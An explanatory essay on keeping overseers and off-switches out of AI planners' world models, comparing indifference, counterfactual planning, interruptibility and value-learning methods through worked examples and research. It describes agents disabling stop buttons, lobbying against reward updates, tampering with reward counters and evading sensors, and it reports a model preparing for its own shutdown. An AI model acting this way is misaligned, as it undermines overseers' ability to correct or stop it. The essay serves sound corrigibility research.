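# Leaving overseers out of an AI planner's world model, and the alignment methods that need them in it

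## Why a planner might be kept from modelling its overseers, and what that costs

An AI planner chooses actions by predicting their results. If it predicts what the people who can switch it off will do, it can also predict how a shutdown would hinder its goal, and a plan that includes disabling the switch may score best. One proposed remedy is to leave those people, or the switch, out of its predictions. This conflicts with another group of safety methods, in which the system learns what people want from what they say, do and approve of, because those methods work only if the system predicts people well.

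*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. In the simplest case, it takes the current state of the environment and a possible action, and gives a probability for each possible next state. A reward function gives each combination of state and action a number that measures progress on the task. A planner runs possible courses of action through the world model, adds up the expected reward for each, and acts on the one with the highest total. Zhu also points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A warehouse robot's model can leave out the weather, for example. Designers can also deliberately leave out the overseer, meaning any person or group able to watch, correct or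 stop the system, as a safety measure.

Some systems have no world model that a designer can open and edit, only a policy, which is a trained rule that maps observations directly to actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that such a policy, if it performs well enough on a large set of simple goals, must encode enough information to simulate its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and it yields methods for extracting the hidden model. Where the result applies, a designer who avoids explicit planning still ends up with a world model, and may only have made the overseer harder to find and remove.

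### A factory agent and its stop button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the standard explanation for those incentives. An agent built to make paperclips would resist a shutdown because it expects fewer paperclips afterwards, even if it has nothing like a fear of death. According to the article, this happens only if the agent understands the world well enough to connect the shutdown with the shortfall. Leaving overseers out of the agent's world model prevents it from making that connection.

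For example, an agent runs a factory for ten steps and can make ten units in each. Its reward is the number of units it makes. With probability 0.5, the operator will press a stop button after step 5, ending production. The agent can use the first step to disable the button instead of making units. The output it expects depends on whether it disables the button and whether its world model includes the stop.

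| | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the world model | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Stop left out | 10 × 10 = 100 | 9 × 10 = 90 |

The planner disables the button when its world model includes the stop. Otherwise, it treats disabling the button as a wasted step and continues production.

The result does not depend on the particular numbers. If the operator presses with probability *p* and disabling takes *c* steps, the informed planner compares 100 − 50*p* with 100 − 10*c*, and disables the button whenever *c* is less than 5*p*. At even odds, it would give up as much as two and a half steps of production to do so. If disabling takes one step, any probability above 0.2 is enough. Leaving the stop out of the model amounts to setting *p* to zero, and then the planner would not give up any production to disable the button. If disabling took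 no steps, the two options would tie, and the omission would give the planner no reason to prefer the working button.

The planner that leaves the button alone also overestimates its output, expecting 100 units when it will make 75 on average. The designer accepts this error, and the loss of 15 units compared with a disabled button, so that the button works.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more generally that, under a set of conditions on its preferences, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the greater the losses it will accept. It will try to prevent the press or cause it, depending on which its preferences favour.

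*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind experiment that closely resembles the factory. An agent on a small grid can reach its goal only through a cell that, half the time, freezes it for the rest of the episode. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. A button off the direct route turns the interruption off, but using it makes the route longer. Of the two learning algorithms tested, A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow ignored it. Rainbow estimates how good a position is from the best action available there, so an interruption does not count against the route that led to it. This required a small change to the program, so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had selected. Neither algorithm plans with an explicit world model, but they differ in the same way as the two rows of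 the table.

It is less clear how much this incentive shows up in current language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models working through a series of questions learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Some models managed to answer later questions anyway. The paper suggests that most of the results for twelve other models may be evidence against widespread resistance. A case from OpenAI is just as ambiguous. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes an internal model that was working as a researcher's assistant when it read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researcher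 and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new environment. It would have done none of this if it had not read the conversation. An OpenAI safety researcher said that this was not yet misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

### Three meanings of omission

People who propose leaving the overseer out mean different things by it, and the severity of the drawbacks depends on which version they mean.

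In the simplest case, the planner is ignorant of its overseers. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which almost certainly neither knows that people could shut it down nor has any way to stop them. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an imagined agent that knows about its off-switch, has a goal, and can interfere with shutdown. Ignorance can also be imposed deliberately. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an epistemic exclusion as a hypothetical limit that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or allows it only a restricted and less accurate kind of model. Nobody had then worked out how to build a lasting one, and it is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. Yudkowsky asks how an AI barred from modelling your basement could predict the rest of the world well without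 in effect working out what is in the basement.

An agent can also appear safe because it misunderstands its environment. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the DeepMind grid without explaining its rules. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored very well on the hidden measure of safe behaviour because it walked straight into the interruption cell. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the cell's symbol, the letter I, for an item to collect, and that when it was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the item up. It might have behaved completely differently if it had understood the symbol.

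A second design lets the system know about the overseer but plan without that knowledge. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) separates a learning world, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from a planning world, a model the agent uses to choose its actions. The designer can deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one. In Holtman's stop-button design, people in the planning world may press the button, but pressing it does not stop the agent there from acting, so the agent has no direct reason to guard against it. The real agent then takes the action that came out best in the planning world.

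In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe an agent in a small grid that gathers rocks because its reward function wrongly favours them. Visiting the user's cell would correct the function to favour diamonds. If the agent considers how the correction would change its later choices, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The second agent is easier to correct, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether ease of correction or this protection matters more.

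With indifference, the agent represents the overseer and the stop, plans with both in view, and gains nothing by interfering. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) gets this result by changing the agent's score instead of its predictions. In every outcome where the stop occurs, the method subtracts the average score of such outcomes and adds the average score the agent would have had without the stop. In the factory, a run that the operator stops is worth 50 units and an uninterrupted one 100, so a stopped run now counts as 50 − 50 + 100 = 100. Leaving the button alone is then worth 100 whatever the odds of a press, against 90 for disabling it. These are the figures in the bottom row of the table, and this time the planner has a correct belief about the operator. However, Arbital reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that an agent with this sort of compensation would not keep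 its shutdown function if it could rewrite itself.

Only ignorance makes the planner unable to represent its overseer. Planners that use indifference methods or counterfactual planning can contain a full description of the overseer, and it may be impossible to tell these two designs apart by their behaviour. Holtman notes that one of the counterfactual planners behaves exactly like an earlier agent that Holtman built with indifference methods. Ignorance removes the information from the whole system, including any part that might have had a good use for it.

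### The case for leaving people out altogether

So far, the things left out of the world model have been a switch and the person holding it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant go further and give reasons to be wary of advanced AI that models people at all. They use "human models" to mean representations a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour and approval, along with models of other aspects of human thought. A system may have these models without any information about its own off-switch, and the reverse is also possible.

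Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern is auditing. Suppose a highly capable AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people check the design before building it. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the checkers probably is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may have used that model to make the design look good. In that case, wherever a good-looking design is easier to produce than a good one, the checkers should expect to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the AI to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, which makes the mark a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject. They concede that leaving people out of the model doesn't remove the problem entirely, because people who reject flawed designs and repair the system that produced them are also slowly selecting for flaws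 they cannot see. But they expect that pressure to be much weaker than the pressure inside a system that optimises against a model of its judges.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error that makes a system pursue the wrong goal is likely to do more harm if the system's objective refers to human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign would make such a system work against everything people value, while the same error in a puzzle-solver would only make it bad at solving puzzles. With an accurate psychological model, a system can also predict people's mistakes and their reactions to its behaviour, so a small change could turn a design that models people well into one that manipulates them. Kumar and Garrabrant offer these as plausible arguments, without measurements to support them. Their argument about auditing seems the hardest to dismiss, because it applies even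 to a system that works as its designers intended.

### What the omission takes away

The transit example also shows a drawback, since it is hard even to state the task without describing what passengers need. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this and add that explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, which is why so many researchers want the machine to infer the intended goal. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is allowed to model minds only in approved, simplified ways. Such an AI could still be extremely good with materials and technology, but the article calls the limit "a very severe restriction" because it blocks several obvious ways of getting a system to learn what its users value.

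Suppose the factory operator now presses stop for a reason. Half the time, a fault sets in after step 5, and every unit made from then on does as much harm as a good unit does good. Measured by what the operator cares about, leaving the button alone is still worth 75, because the operator ends the bad runs in time. Disabling it is now worth only 40, because the agent makes 40 good units in the four productive steps before the fault, and the last five steps add or subtract 50 with equal probability. An agent that understood this would have a positive reason to keep the button working. It would also need to know that the operator can recognise a fault and presses stop when there is one, which requires a human model. A planner whose world model omits the stop lacks this knowledge. It leaves the button alone, but it would do the same if the operator pressed at random, and it can learn nothing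 from a press.

Several leading approaches to alignment rely on this kind of knowledge. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine has reason to preserve its off-switch if it is uncertain how much an outcome is worth and treats the human's actions as evidence about that. The same idea underlies assistance games, in which a machine serves preferences it must learn from a person's behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant find that the usual versions of value learning, debate between AI systems and recursive reward modelling also rely on modelling humans, though they think some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person giving feedback. They do not claim their case against human models is decisive. They write that modelling people is important to do very well if it is a good idea and best avoided entirely if it is a bad one,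 and they advise designers to decide early.

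## How to build a planner that ignores its off-switch

Keeping an off-switch secret protects people only until the system finds out about it. Counterfactual planning, which Holtman set out in 2021, lets the system learn a great deal about the switch and the people near it, because the designer controls which parts of that knowledge affect its choice of actions.

### From a record of observations to an action

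The agent keeps a record of every state it has observed, the action it took there and the state that followed. A learning system turns this record into a prediction function, *L*, which serves as the agent's world model. Holtman writes *S* for the way the environment really responds, and calls the learning reasonable once *L* approximates *S* well enough for the task. This standard depends only on how well *L* predicts, so an agent can meet it while collecting little reward. Holtman thinks separating prediction from reward makes the stop-button problem tractable.

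The agent then builds a planning world from *L*, the current state and a reward function, and finds the policy with the highest expected reward in that world. It takes the action this policy prescribes for the current state, records the result, and builds a new planning world for the next step. The designer can also change the planning world in ways that don't involve a button. One of Holtman's simplest agents plans only *N* steps ahead, although it keeps acting indefinitely. It never develops a capability that would take more than *N* steps to increase its reward, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

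For the stop button, Holtman adds an operating mode, *m*, to the learning world. The resulting design is the safety interlock agent, an interlock being a mechanism that stops a machine under set conditions. If *o* is the record and *s* the current state, its rule is:

- action(*o*, *s*, *m*) = *plan*(*s*) if *m* = go
- action(*o*, *s*, *m*) = *Null* if *m* = stop

Here *plan* is the best policy in the planning world built from *o*, and *Null* means doing nothing. The mode changes permanently to stop if someone presses the button, the agent runs longer than a set time, or its expected score in the planning world exceeds a set limit.

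The mode exists only in the learning world, so a button press has no effect in the planning world, even if *L* correctly predicts the press. In the ten-step factory, the agent therefore leaves the button alone. The operator presses it after step 5, the mode changes, and production ends at 50 units. The designer leaves the mode variable out of the planning world's outer structure, so nobody has to search inside *L*, which may be almost a black box, for whatever represents being switched off.

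The time limit is there in case the overseers become unable to act. The score limit guards against an agent that gains power, through intelligence or resources, faster than people can respond. A factory owner might set it at 150. Ordinary production, worth 100, would then continue, but an agent that found a plan worth 10,000 would halt before taking the first step. The planning world leaves out this limit too, so the agent has no direct reason to keep its expected score below it.

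### Indifference in a planning world

Holtman gives indifference an exact definition. A planner is indifferent to a variable *X* in its planning world if replacing whatever determines *X* with a probability distribution *D* gives the same expected score for every possible *D*.

A designer can often check whether a planner is indifferent to a variable *X* by looking at a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows leads from one of the planner's actions, through *X*, to a reward, the planner is indifferent to *X*. Designers can therefore create indifference by deleting or rerouting arrows, but it is easy to go too far. For example, deleting every reward makes the planner useless because it becomes indifferent to everything.

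The definition covers only variables that the diagram shows separately. In the interlock agent's planning world, the button is part of the general state of the environment, which leads to reward. Holtman therefore claims only that this agent has no *direct* incentive to protect itself from the button. It could still have an indirect one, for instance if it planned to coerce people and blocking their access to the button would make its threats more effective.

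### A planner that accepts a new reward function

A stop button is of limited use when people want the agent to keep working, but towards a better goal. In Holtman's example, an agent's owners want it to make people happy, and they start by rewarding it for the number of people smiling. When the agent finds a loophole, they use an input terminal to send it a new reward function that does not count people on smile-inducing drugs. They can also use the terminal to send an emergency-stop function prepared in advance.

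Without further precautions, the terminal is dangerous. Suppose the current reward function counts paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a false reward function that returns 10^10000 at every step, whatever happens.

| How the planning world scores later steps | Make paperclips | Enter the false function |
|---|---|---|
| With whatever function the terminal then holds | 10 now, at most 10 next | 0 now, 10^10000 next |
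| With the present function throughout | 10 now, at most 10 next | 0 now, at most 10 next |

The agent in the top row enters the false function. If people guarded the terminal and the agent had only a 1% chance of beating them, fighting would still have an expected value of 10^9998, so the agent would start the fight.

The agent in the bottom row makes paperclips. Its planning world reads a reward function from the terminal once, at the start, and uses it to score every later step. The terminal's later signals are still in the model, but no arrow leads from them to a reward or to the agent's planned actions, so the planner is exactly indifferent to them. When people send a new function, the agent builds its next planning world around it and changes its behaviour at once. Before then, it has no direct reason to hurry or delay the update.

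This indifference applies only to the signal, not to the metal box that sends it. The box is part of the environment, and an agent that makes paperclips could use it as scrap. Holtman suggests putting the box far from the factory and keeping more easily obtained metal and spare parts nearby.

### The balancing term

Before counterfactual planning, researchers got similar behaviour by keeping the predictions accurate and adjusting the reward, as Armstrong did with the compensated factory run. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. At the door, it loses reward if a human check shows it misjudged someone's age. At the bar, it earns reward for serving people who have wristbands. A robot that adds up both rewards gives everyone a wristband, because this earns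 about 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

The remedy is to give the robot a correction when it changes jobs, equal to the reward it could still have expected under the door rules minus the reward it now expects under the bar rules. The extra wristbands then gain it nothing, and it goes back to judging people by how old they look. But the robot would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest shrinking the subtracted amount by a small fraction, which should make the correction more stable.

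They also prove that changing an agent's beliefs can have the same effect as changing its rewards. If an agent cannot influence the probability of an event, it behaves the same way whether it acts as though the event were impossible or has accurate beliefs and receives a fixed reward, *c*, in place of its usual reward whenever the event happens. In the factory, the event could be the operator's *decision* to press, which happens half the time whatever the agent does. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5*c* + 50 and disabling it 0.5*c* + 45, so the agent leaves it alone for any *c*. If the fixed reward instead depends on a *successful* press, which the agent can prevent, leaving the button alone is still worth 0.5*c* + 50, but disabling it is worth 90, so the agent disables it if *c* is below 80. The equivalence therefore no longer holds when the agent can affect the event, and an agent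 able to persuade its operator could affect the decision too.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, deals with events that the agent can affect. The agent has a fixed outer reward function, which refers to a replaceable inner one supplied through an input terminal. Let *i* be the inner function now at the terminal, *p* the one that was there a step earlier, and *x* everything else in the world. For a step that takes the rest of the world from *x* to *x′*, the agent receives

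*i*(*x*, *x′*) + *V*ₚ − *V*ᵢ

where *V*ₚ is the total that an agent devoted permanently to the old function could still expect from the current state, and *V*ᵢ is the same total for the new function. The difference between them is the balancing term. If nobody has changed the function, *i* and *p* are the same and the term is zero. After a change, it pays the agent exactly what the change cost it, or takes away exactly what the change gained.

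### Lobbying in a car factory

Holtman tested the balancing term in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The first reward function gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people worried about global warming send a new function, which gives −2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying. Each lobbying step delays the new function by *L* steps, where *L* is lobbying power, not the prediction function. Holtman ran the simulation with values of *L* from 0 to 5 and counted an agent as perfectly safe if it never lobbied.

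The baseline agent, which has no balancing term, lobbied to delay the update when its lobbying was effective enough. With enough lobbying power, it prevented the update altogether. The protected agent did not lobby at any level of power. It built petrol cars until the update and electric cars afterwards.

Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a step of petrol production is worth 20 points before the update, and a step of electric production is worth 10 after it. Lobbying for a step means making one fewer petrol car, which loses 2 points. The baseline agent gains 10 points for each step of delay, so lobbying increases its total reward whenever the lobbying power *L* is above 0.2. When *L* is 1, nineteen lobbying steps push the update past the end of the run.

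| Total score when *L* = 1 | No lobbying | 19 lobbying steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310 | 6 × 20 + 19 × 18 = 462 |
| Agent with balancing term | 310 + (380 − 190) = 500 | 462 |

When the update arrives on time, the agent could still have earned 380 points under the old function over the remaining 19 steps, and it can earn 190 under the new one. The balancing term adds the missing 190. The protected agent therefore gets 500 points no matter when the update comes, less 2 for each lobbying step.

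Holtman points out that making the agent safer in this simulation may not make the world safer. If the people changed their minds and sent the petrol function again, the agent would go back to building petrol cars without interfering. The result also depends on the people having only one way to respond. In a second simulation, where they can attack the factory if it ignores their update, the protected agent sometimes lobbies too.

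### What the proofs guarantee

Holtman proves two properties of the protected agent. The first is that in every state, it takes the same action as an agent that would follow the present inner function forever. The proof works backwards from the end of the run. With compensation included, the future from the next step onwards is always worth as much as if the present function had stayed in place, whatever arrives at the terminal. No action can change the compensation for an update that has already arrived. The agent therefore does best by choosing the best action for the present function, as though no further updates were coming.

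The second property is indifference to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. Take two worlds that differ only in what determines those signals, one where a committee sends updates and one where they arrive at random, for example. The agent chooses the same action in both. This proof needs an isolation condition, which Holtman calls C2:

*P*(*x′* | *i*₁, *p*₁, *x*, *a*) = *P*(*x′* | *i*₂, *p*₂, *x*, *a*)

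The condition means that changing the signals inside the agent's computer affects what happens next in the rest of the world only through the agent's action, *a*. A sensor elsewhere in the factory would break the condition if it read those signals directly, but a sensor on the terminal would not, even if its readings always matched the signals. The terminal's physical parts belong to *x*, so the agent may still have a use for them.

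Holtman extends the design to an agent that has to learn how the world works. It learns one function to predict the terminal's signals and another to predict everything else, and the second function does not receive the signals as input. The isolation condition therefore holds inside the agent's model even if the real world violates it, and the agent has the second property before it has learned anything. Holtman adds, without proof, that the agent would behave exactly the same if it assumed that the terminal's signal would never change. A correct forecast of when people will intervene therefore makes no difference to what the agent does.

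*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on methods of this kind by showing that no single reward function, added up over time in the usual way, can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of decision problems. The paper's remedy is to keep several reward functions in a strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. The result does not contradict Holtman's proofs, which establish weaker guarantees. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), one of the five criteria is that any new agents the system creates must also be corrigible, while Holtman lists the creation of agents without a stop button among the remaining concerns.

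### Agents that ignore changes to their reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar design as a way to stop agents from rewriting their own rewards. A standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in use at the time. The proposed agent scores every future state with its present reward function, as in the bottom row of the paperclip table, so it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards.

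The car factory example shows that this change alone does not make an agent accept correction. Suppose an agent scores everything with the petrol function but foresees that it will build electric cars after the update. The petrol function gives those cars 1 point each, so the agent expects 310 points without lobbying and 462 with nineteen lobbying steps. These are the same totals as the baseline agent's, and it lobbies. If it instead plans as though it will build petrol cars until the end, it expects 500 points without lobbying and 462 with it, so it does not lobby. This second agent resembles the one that gathered diamonds in the rocks-and-diamonds grid after letting the user correct it. Holtman's input-terminal agent also assumes that its present function will both score every later step and guide every later action.

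The paper proves that an agent of this kind has no reason to influence its reward function under two conditions. First, the function must not directly affect the rest of the world, a requirement close to Holtman's isolation condition. Second, the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on which function is installed. The first condition could easily fail in practice. If others could read the agent's reward function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

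Some existing learning algorithms may ignore such changes without being designed to. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which Rainbow is based on, may be one of them. Rainbow's behaviour in the DeepMind grid is consistent with this.

### Would an intelligent agent see through the edit?

Holtman rejects the argument that a sufficiently intelligent interlock agent would remove its interlocks because they reduce the production it is rewarded for. In Holtman's view, this confuses the real agent with the agent in the planning world. Only the planning-world agent has the production reward, and nothing in that world can stop it. The real agent can also be described as maximising a reward, which is 1 whenever it takes the action its rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, halting when someone presses the button is rational.

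The second half of this reply shows only that rationality does not require the agent to resist. As Holtman says, the same trick makes any behaviour rational, so it would work equally well for an agent that fought its operators.

The first half is much stronger because it is about how the machine works. Greater intelligence could make the agent's *L* more accurate or improve its search for policies, but the agent would still plan in a world where a press loses it nothing. Even with perfect predictions, the factory agent would still compare 100 with 90. Holtman's 2020 paper compares this kind of agent to a government office that keeps awarding grants under the existing policy until that policy changes, even though the staff know that the change is coming and that the grants are not working.

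But the reply assumes that *L* has not learned the effect of the stop, and the agent's own record could mislead it. Once the stop takes effect, the agent does nothing and production ends, so the record contains many cases of a pressed button followed by an idle factory, and none in which the agent kept working after a press. A learning system could conclude that the press itself shuts down the machines, whatever commands the agent sends. With that *L*, the planning world would again show production ending after a press, and the agent would compare 75 with 90 and disable the button.

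Holtman discusses a related error, in which *L* predicts the machinery's behaviour from a model of the agent's own computer instead of from the action under consideration. Such a model can match every past observation. Holtman answers that *L* has to be right about all combinations of states and actions, including those that have never occurred, and that a preference for simple explanations, together with some random exploration, will usually achieve this. Random exploration is less helpful for the stop button, since an agent that explored at random after a press would not have stopped. A designer might supply the missing cases from a simulator, as Holtman's framework allows the record to begin with earlier training runs.

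Predicting the results of actions that nobody took is still hard for learned models. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tested this in work unrelated to shutdown. For example, after a boat missed its mooring, the system had to choose the heading that would have worked in the same current. A model designed for such questions chose a successful command in 35 to 69% of cases, compared with 9 to 25% for an ordinary trained predictor.

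An agent could also destroy an interlock without discovering that its world model has been edited. Suppose its reward comes from a paperclip counter connected to its computer. It would score more by writing a huge number directly into the computer's input, and it might damage the interlock software in the process, because nothing in its planning world gives that software any value. Holtman proposes capping the reward and surrounding the computer with sensors that trigger a penalty. If the penalty is 200 times the most that tampering could gain, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the sensors has an expected penalty of twice the possible gain. This works only if the agent correctly predicts what the sensors will detect. In a thought experiment from the 2020 paper, an agent paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the computer building. Its learning system has never seen such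 a robot and wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss it.

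## What an agent can and cannot respect without representing it

An agent that ignores its off-switch has no direct reason to interfere with it, but its overseers may also need the agent to repair a broken switch or tell them about a fault they have not noticed. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) gives two overlapping lists of requirements. Under the general list, an agent should tolerate correction and preferably assist it, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds. Under the second list, which concerns a shutdown button, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary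 goal.

The table shows which of these behaviours a planner could have with no representation of oversight. A planner has no such representation if it chooses its actions without using any information about people's ability to stop or correct it. Holtman's counterfactual planner fits this definition even if its learned world model fully describes the operator.

| Behaviour | Closest 2015 requirement | Possible with no representation of oversight? | Why |
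|---|---|---|---|
| Being stoppable | Shut down after a press | Yes | Equipment outside the planner can block its commands |
| Not resisting | Do not prevent or cause a press, or manipulate people | Yes, where the only motive would be the stop itself | A planner that predicts no loss from a press gains nothing by preventing it |
| Not breaking the switch by accident | Preserve the ability to shut the system down | Only with outside protection | To the planner, the switch is an ordinary object |
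| Keeping the switch in repair | Repair safety measures or report the damage | Only if designers list the parts to maintain | The planner has no other reason to spend effort on them |
| Passing the stop on to sub-agents | Build only agents that obey shutdown commands | Only if designers build it into the available parts | Leaving the stop out usually saves effort |
| Informing or asking the overseer | Report broken safety measures; assist correction | No, beyond fixed alarms and logs | What to report depends on what people know and need |

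Even a simple stop can require planning. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent in the middle of constructing a building. If it lets go of its heavy machinery immediately, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent may have to keep running for days. Designers can write a safe stopping routine in advance, but only for situations they have foreseen. The agent does not need to know what the routine is for.

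### Learning from interruptions

An agent that stops when told to may still learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, only to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, the average reward for outdoor work falls from 1 to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

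In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy rather than changing what the environment does to the robot. The replacement policy might be to stand still or back away from a cliff. The robot's record then looks as though the robot chose those actions itself. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

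Whether an agent learns this depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. When the action produces a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for any action *a′*
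- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the agent takes next

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Like Rainbow in the DeepMind grid, Q-learning computes its target from the best action available in *s′*, even if an interruption forces the agent to take a worse one. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates approach the values they would have had without interruptions. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so Sarsa learns how much each route is worth when people keep interrupting.

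Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns, using an agent that earns 0.9 at every step if it stays where it is. It can instead earn 1 by moving to a second position, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth nothing. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 in total, and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first position, where it avoids them. A modified version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its values using a next action *a′* drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, so it learns the same values as it would without interruptions.

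These guarantees hold only in the limit, and they require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also require interruptions to fail sometimes, because an agent that people always stopped in the same place could never learn what else it could do there. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, an interruption takes effect at step *t* with probability 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant no greater than 1. If *c* is 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail at step one million. Each step's interruption succeeds or fails independently, so if someone holds the button down for two steps, both attempts fail only about 0.5% of the time. A smaller *c* makes interruptions more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

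Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised planner that can learn to act well in any computable deterministic environment, so great intelligence does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. They are unsure whether all algorithms, such as those that search directly for a good policy, can easily be made safe to interrupt. A2C, which learned to use the button in the DeepMind grid, also adjusts its policy directly.

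Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions for later work. A robot that goes offline for an hour at 2 a.m. every night should first bring its work to a point where the pause does little harm. An agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to do this, and they think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### An agent in a sealed room

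An agent may know about the outside world and still have no reason to interfere with it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. An operator in the room reads the agent's messages, types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. By the time the operator can do anything outside, the agent has received all of the episode's reward, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world.

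The agent can still have reasons to influence the operator inside the room. If it is getting a reward of 1 per step and the operator wants to leave with 40 steps to go, it would lose 40, so it has a reason to persuade the operator to stay. A time limit on each episode restricts how much it can gain this way. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the agent could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. They do not think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

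The locked door is not enough if the agent is wrong about where its reward comes from. Its past observations are equally consistent with the reward being the number the operator gives or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it believed the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changed the stored number. The design therefore favours world models that need little memory to predict events during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode is over.

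Cohen and colleagues assume that any accurate model with the dangerous belief would need more memory than the true one. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will probably settle permanently on harmless models. The algorithm is far too demanding to run, and the proof does not cover the agent's behaviour before it settles. The design still depends on a kind of omission, because the memory penalty favours models that leave out what happens outside during an episode.

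### What a blind planner breaks

A planner with no reason to disable its stop button may still take it apart for the materials. Suppose that in the ten-step factory, dismantling the button takes one step and yields parts that add 15 units to the output. A planner whose world model omits the button's stopping function treats it like any other box of parts. It can make 100 units by leaving the button alone or 90 + 15 = 105 by dismantling it, so it dismantles it. Leaving the stopping function out of the model therefore protects the button only while its parts add less output than is lost by removing them. Holtman's precautions for the input terminal work by changing this comparison.

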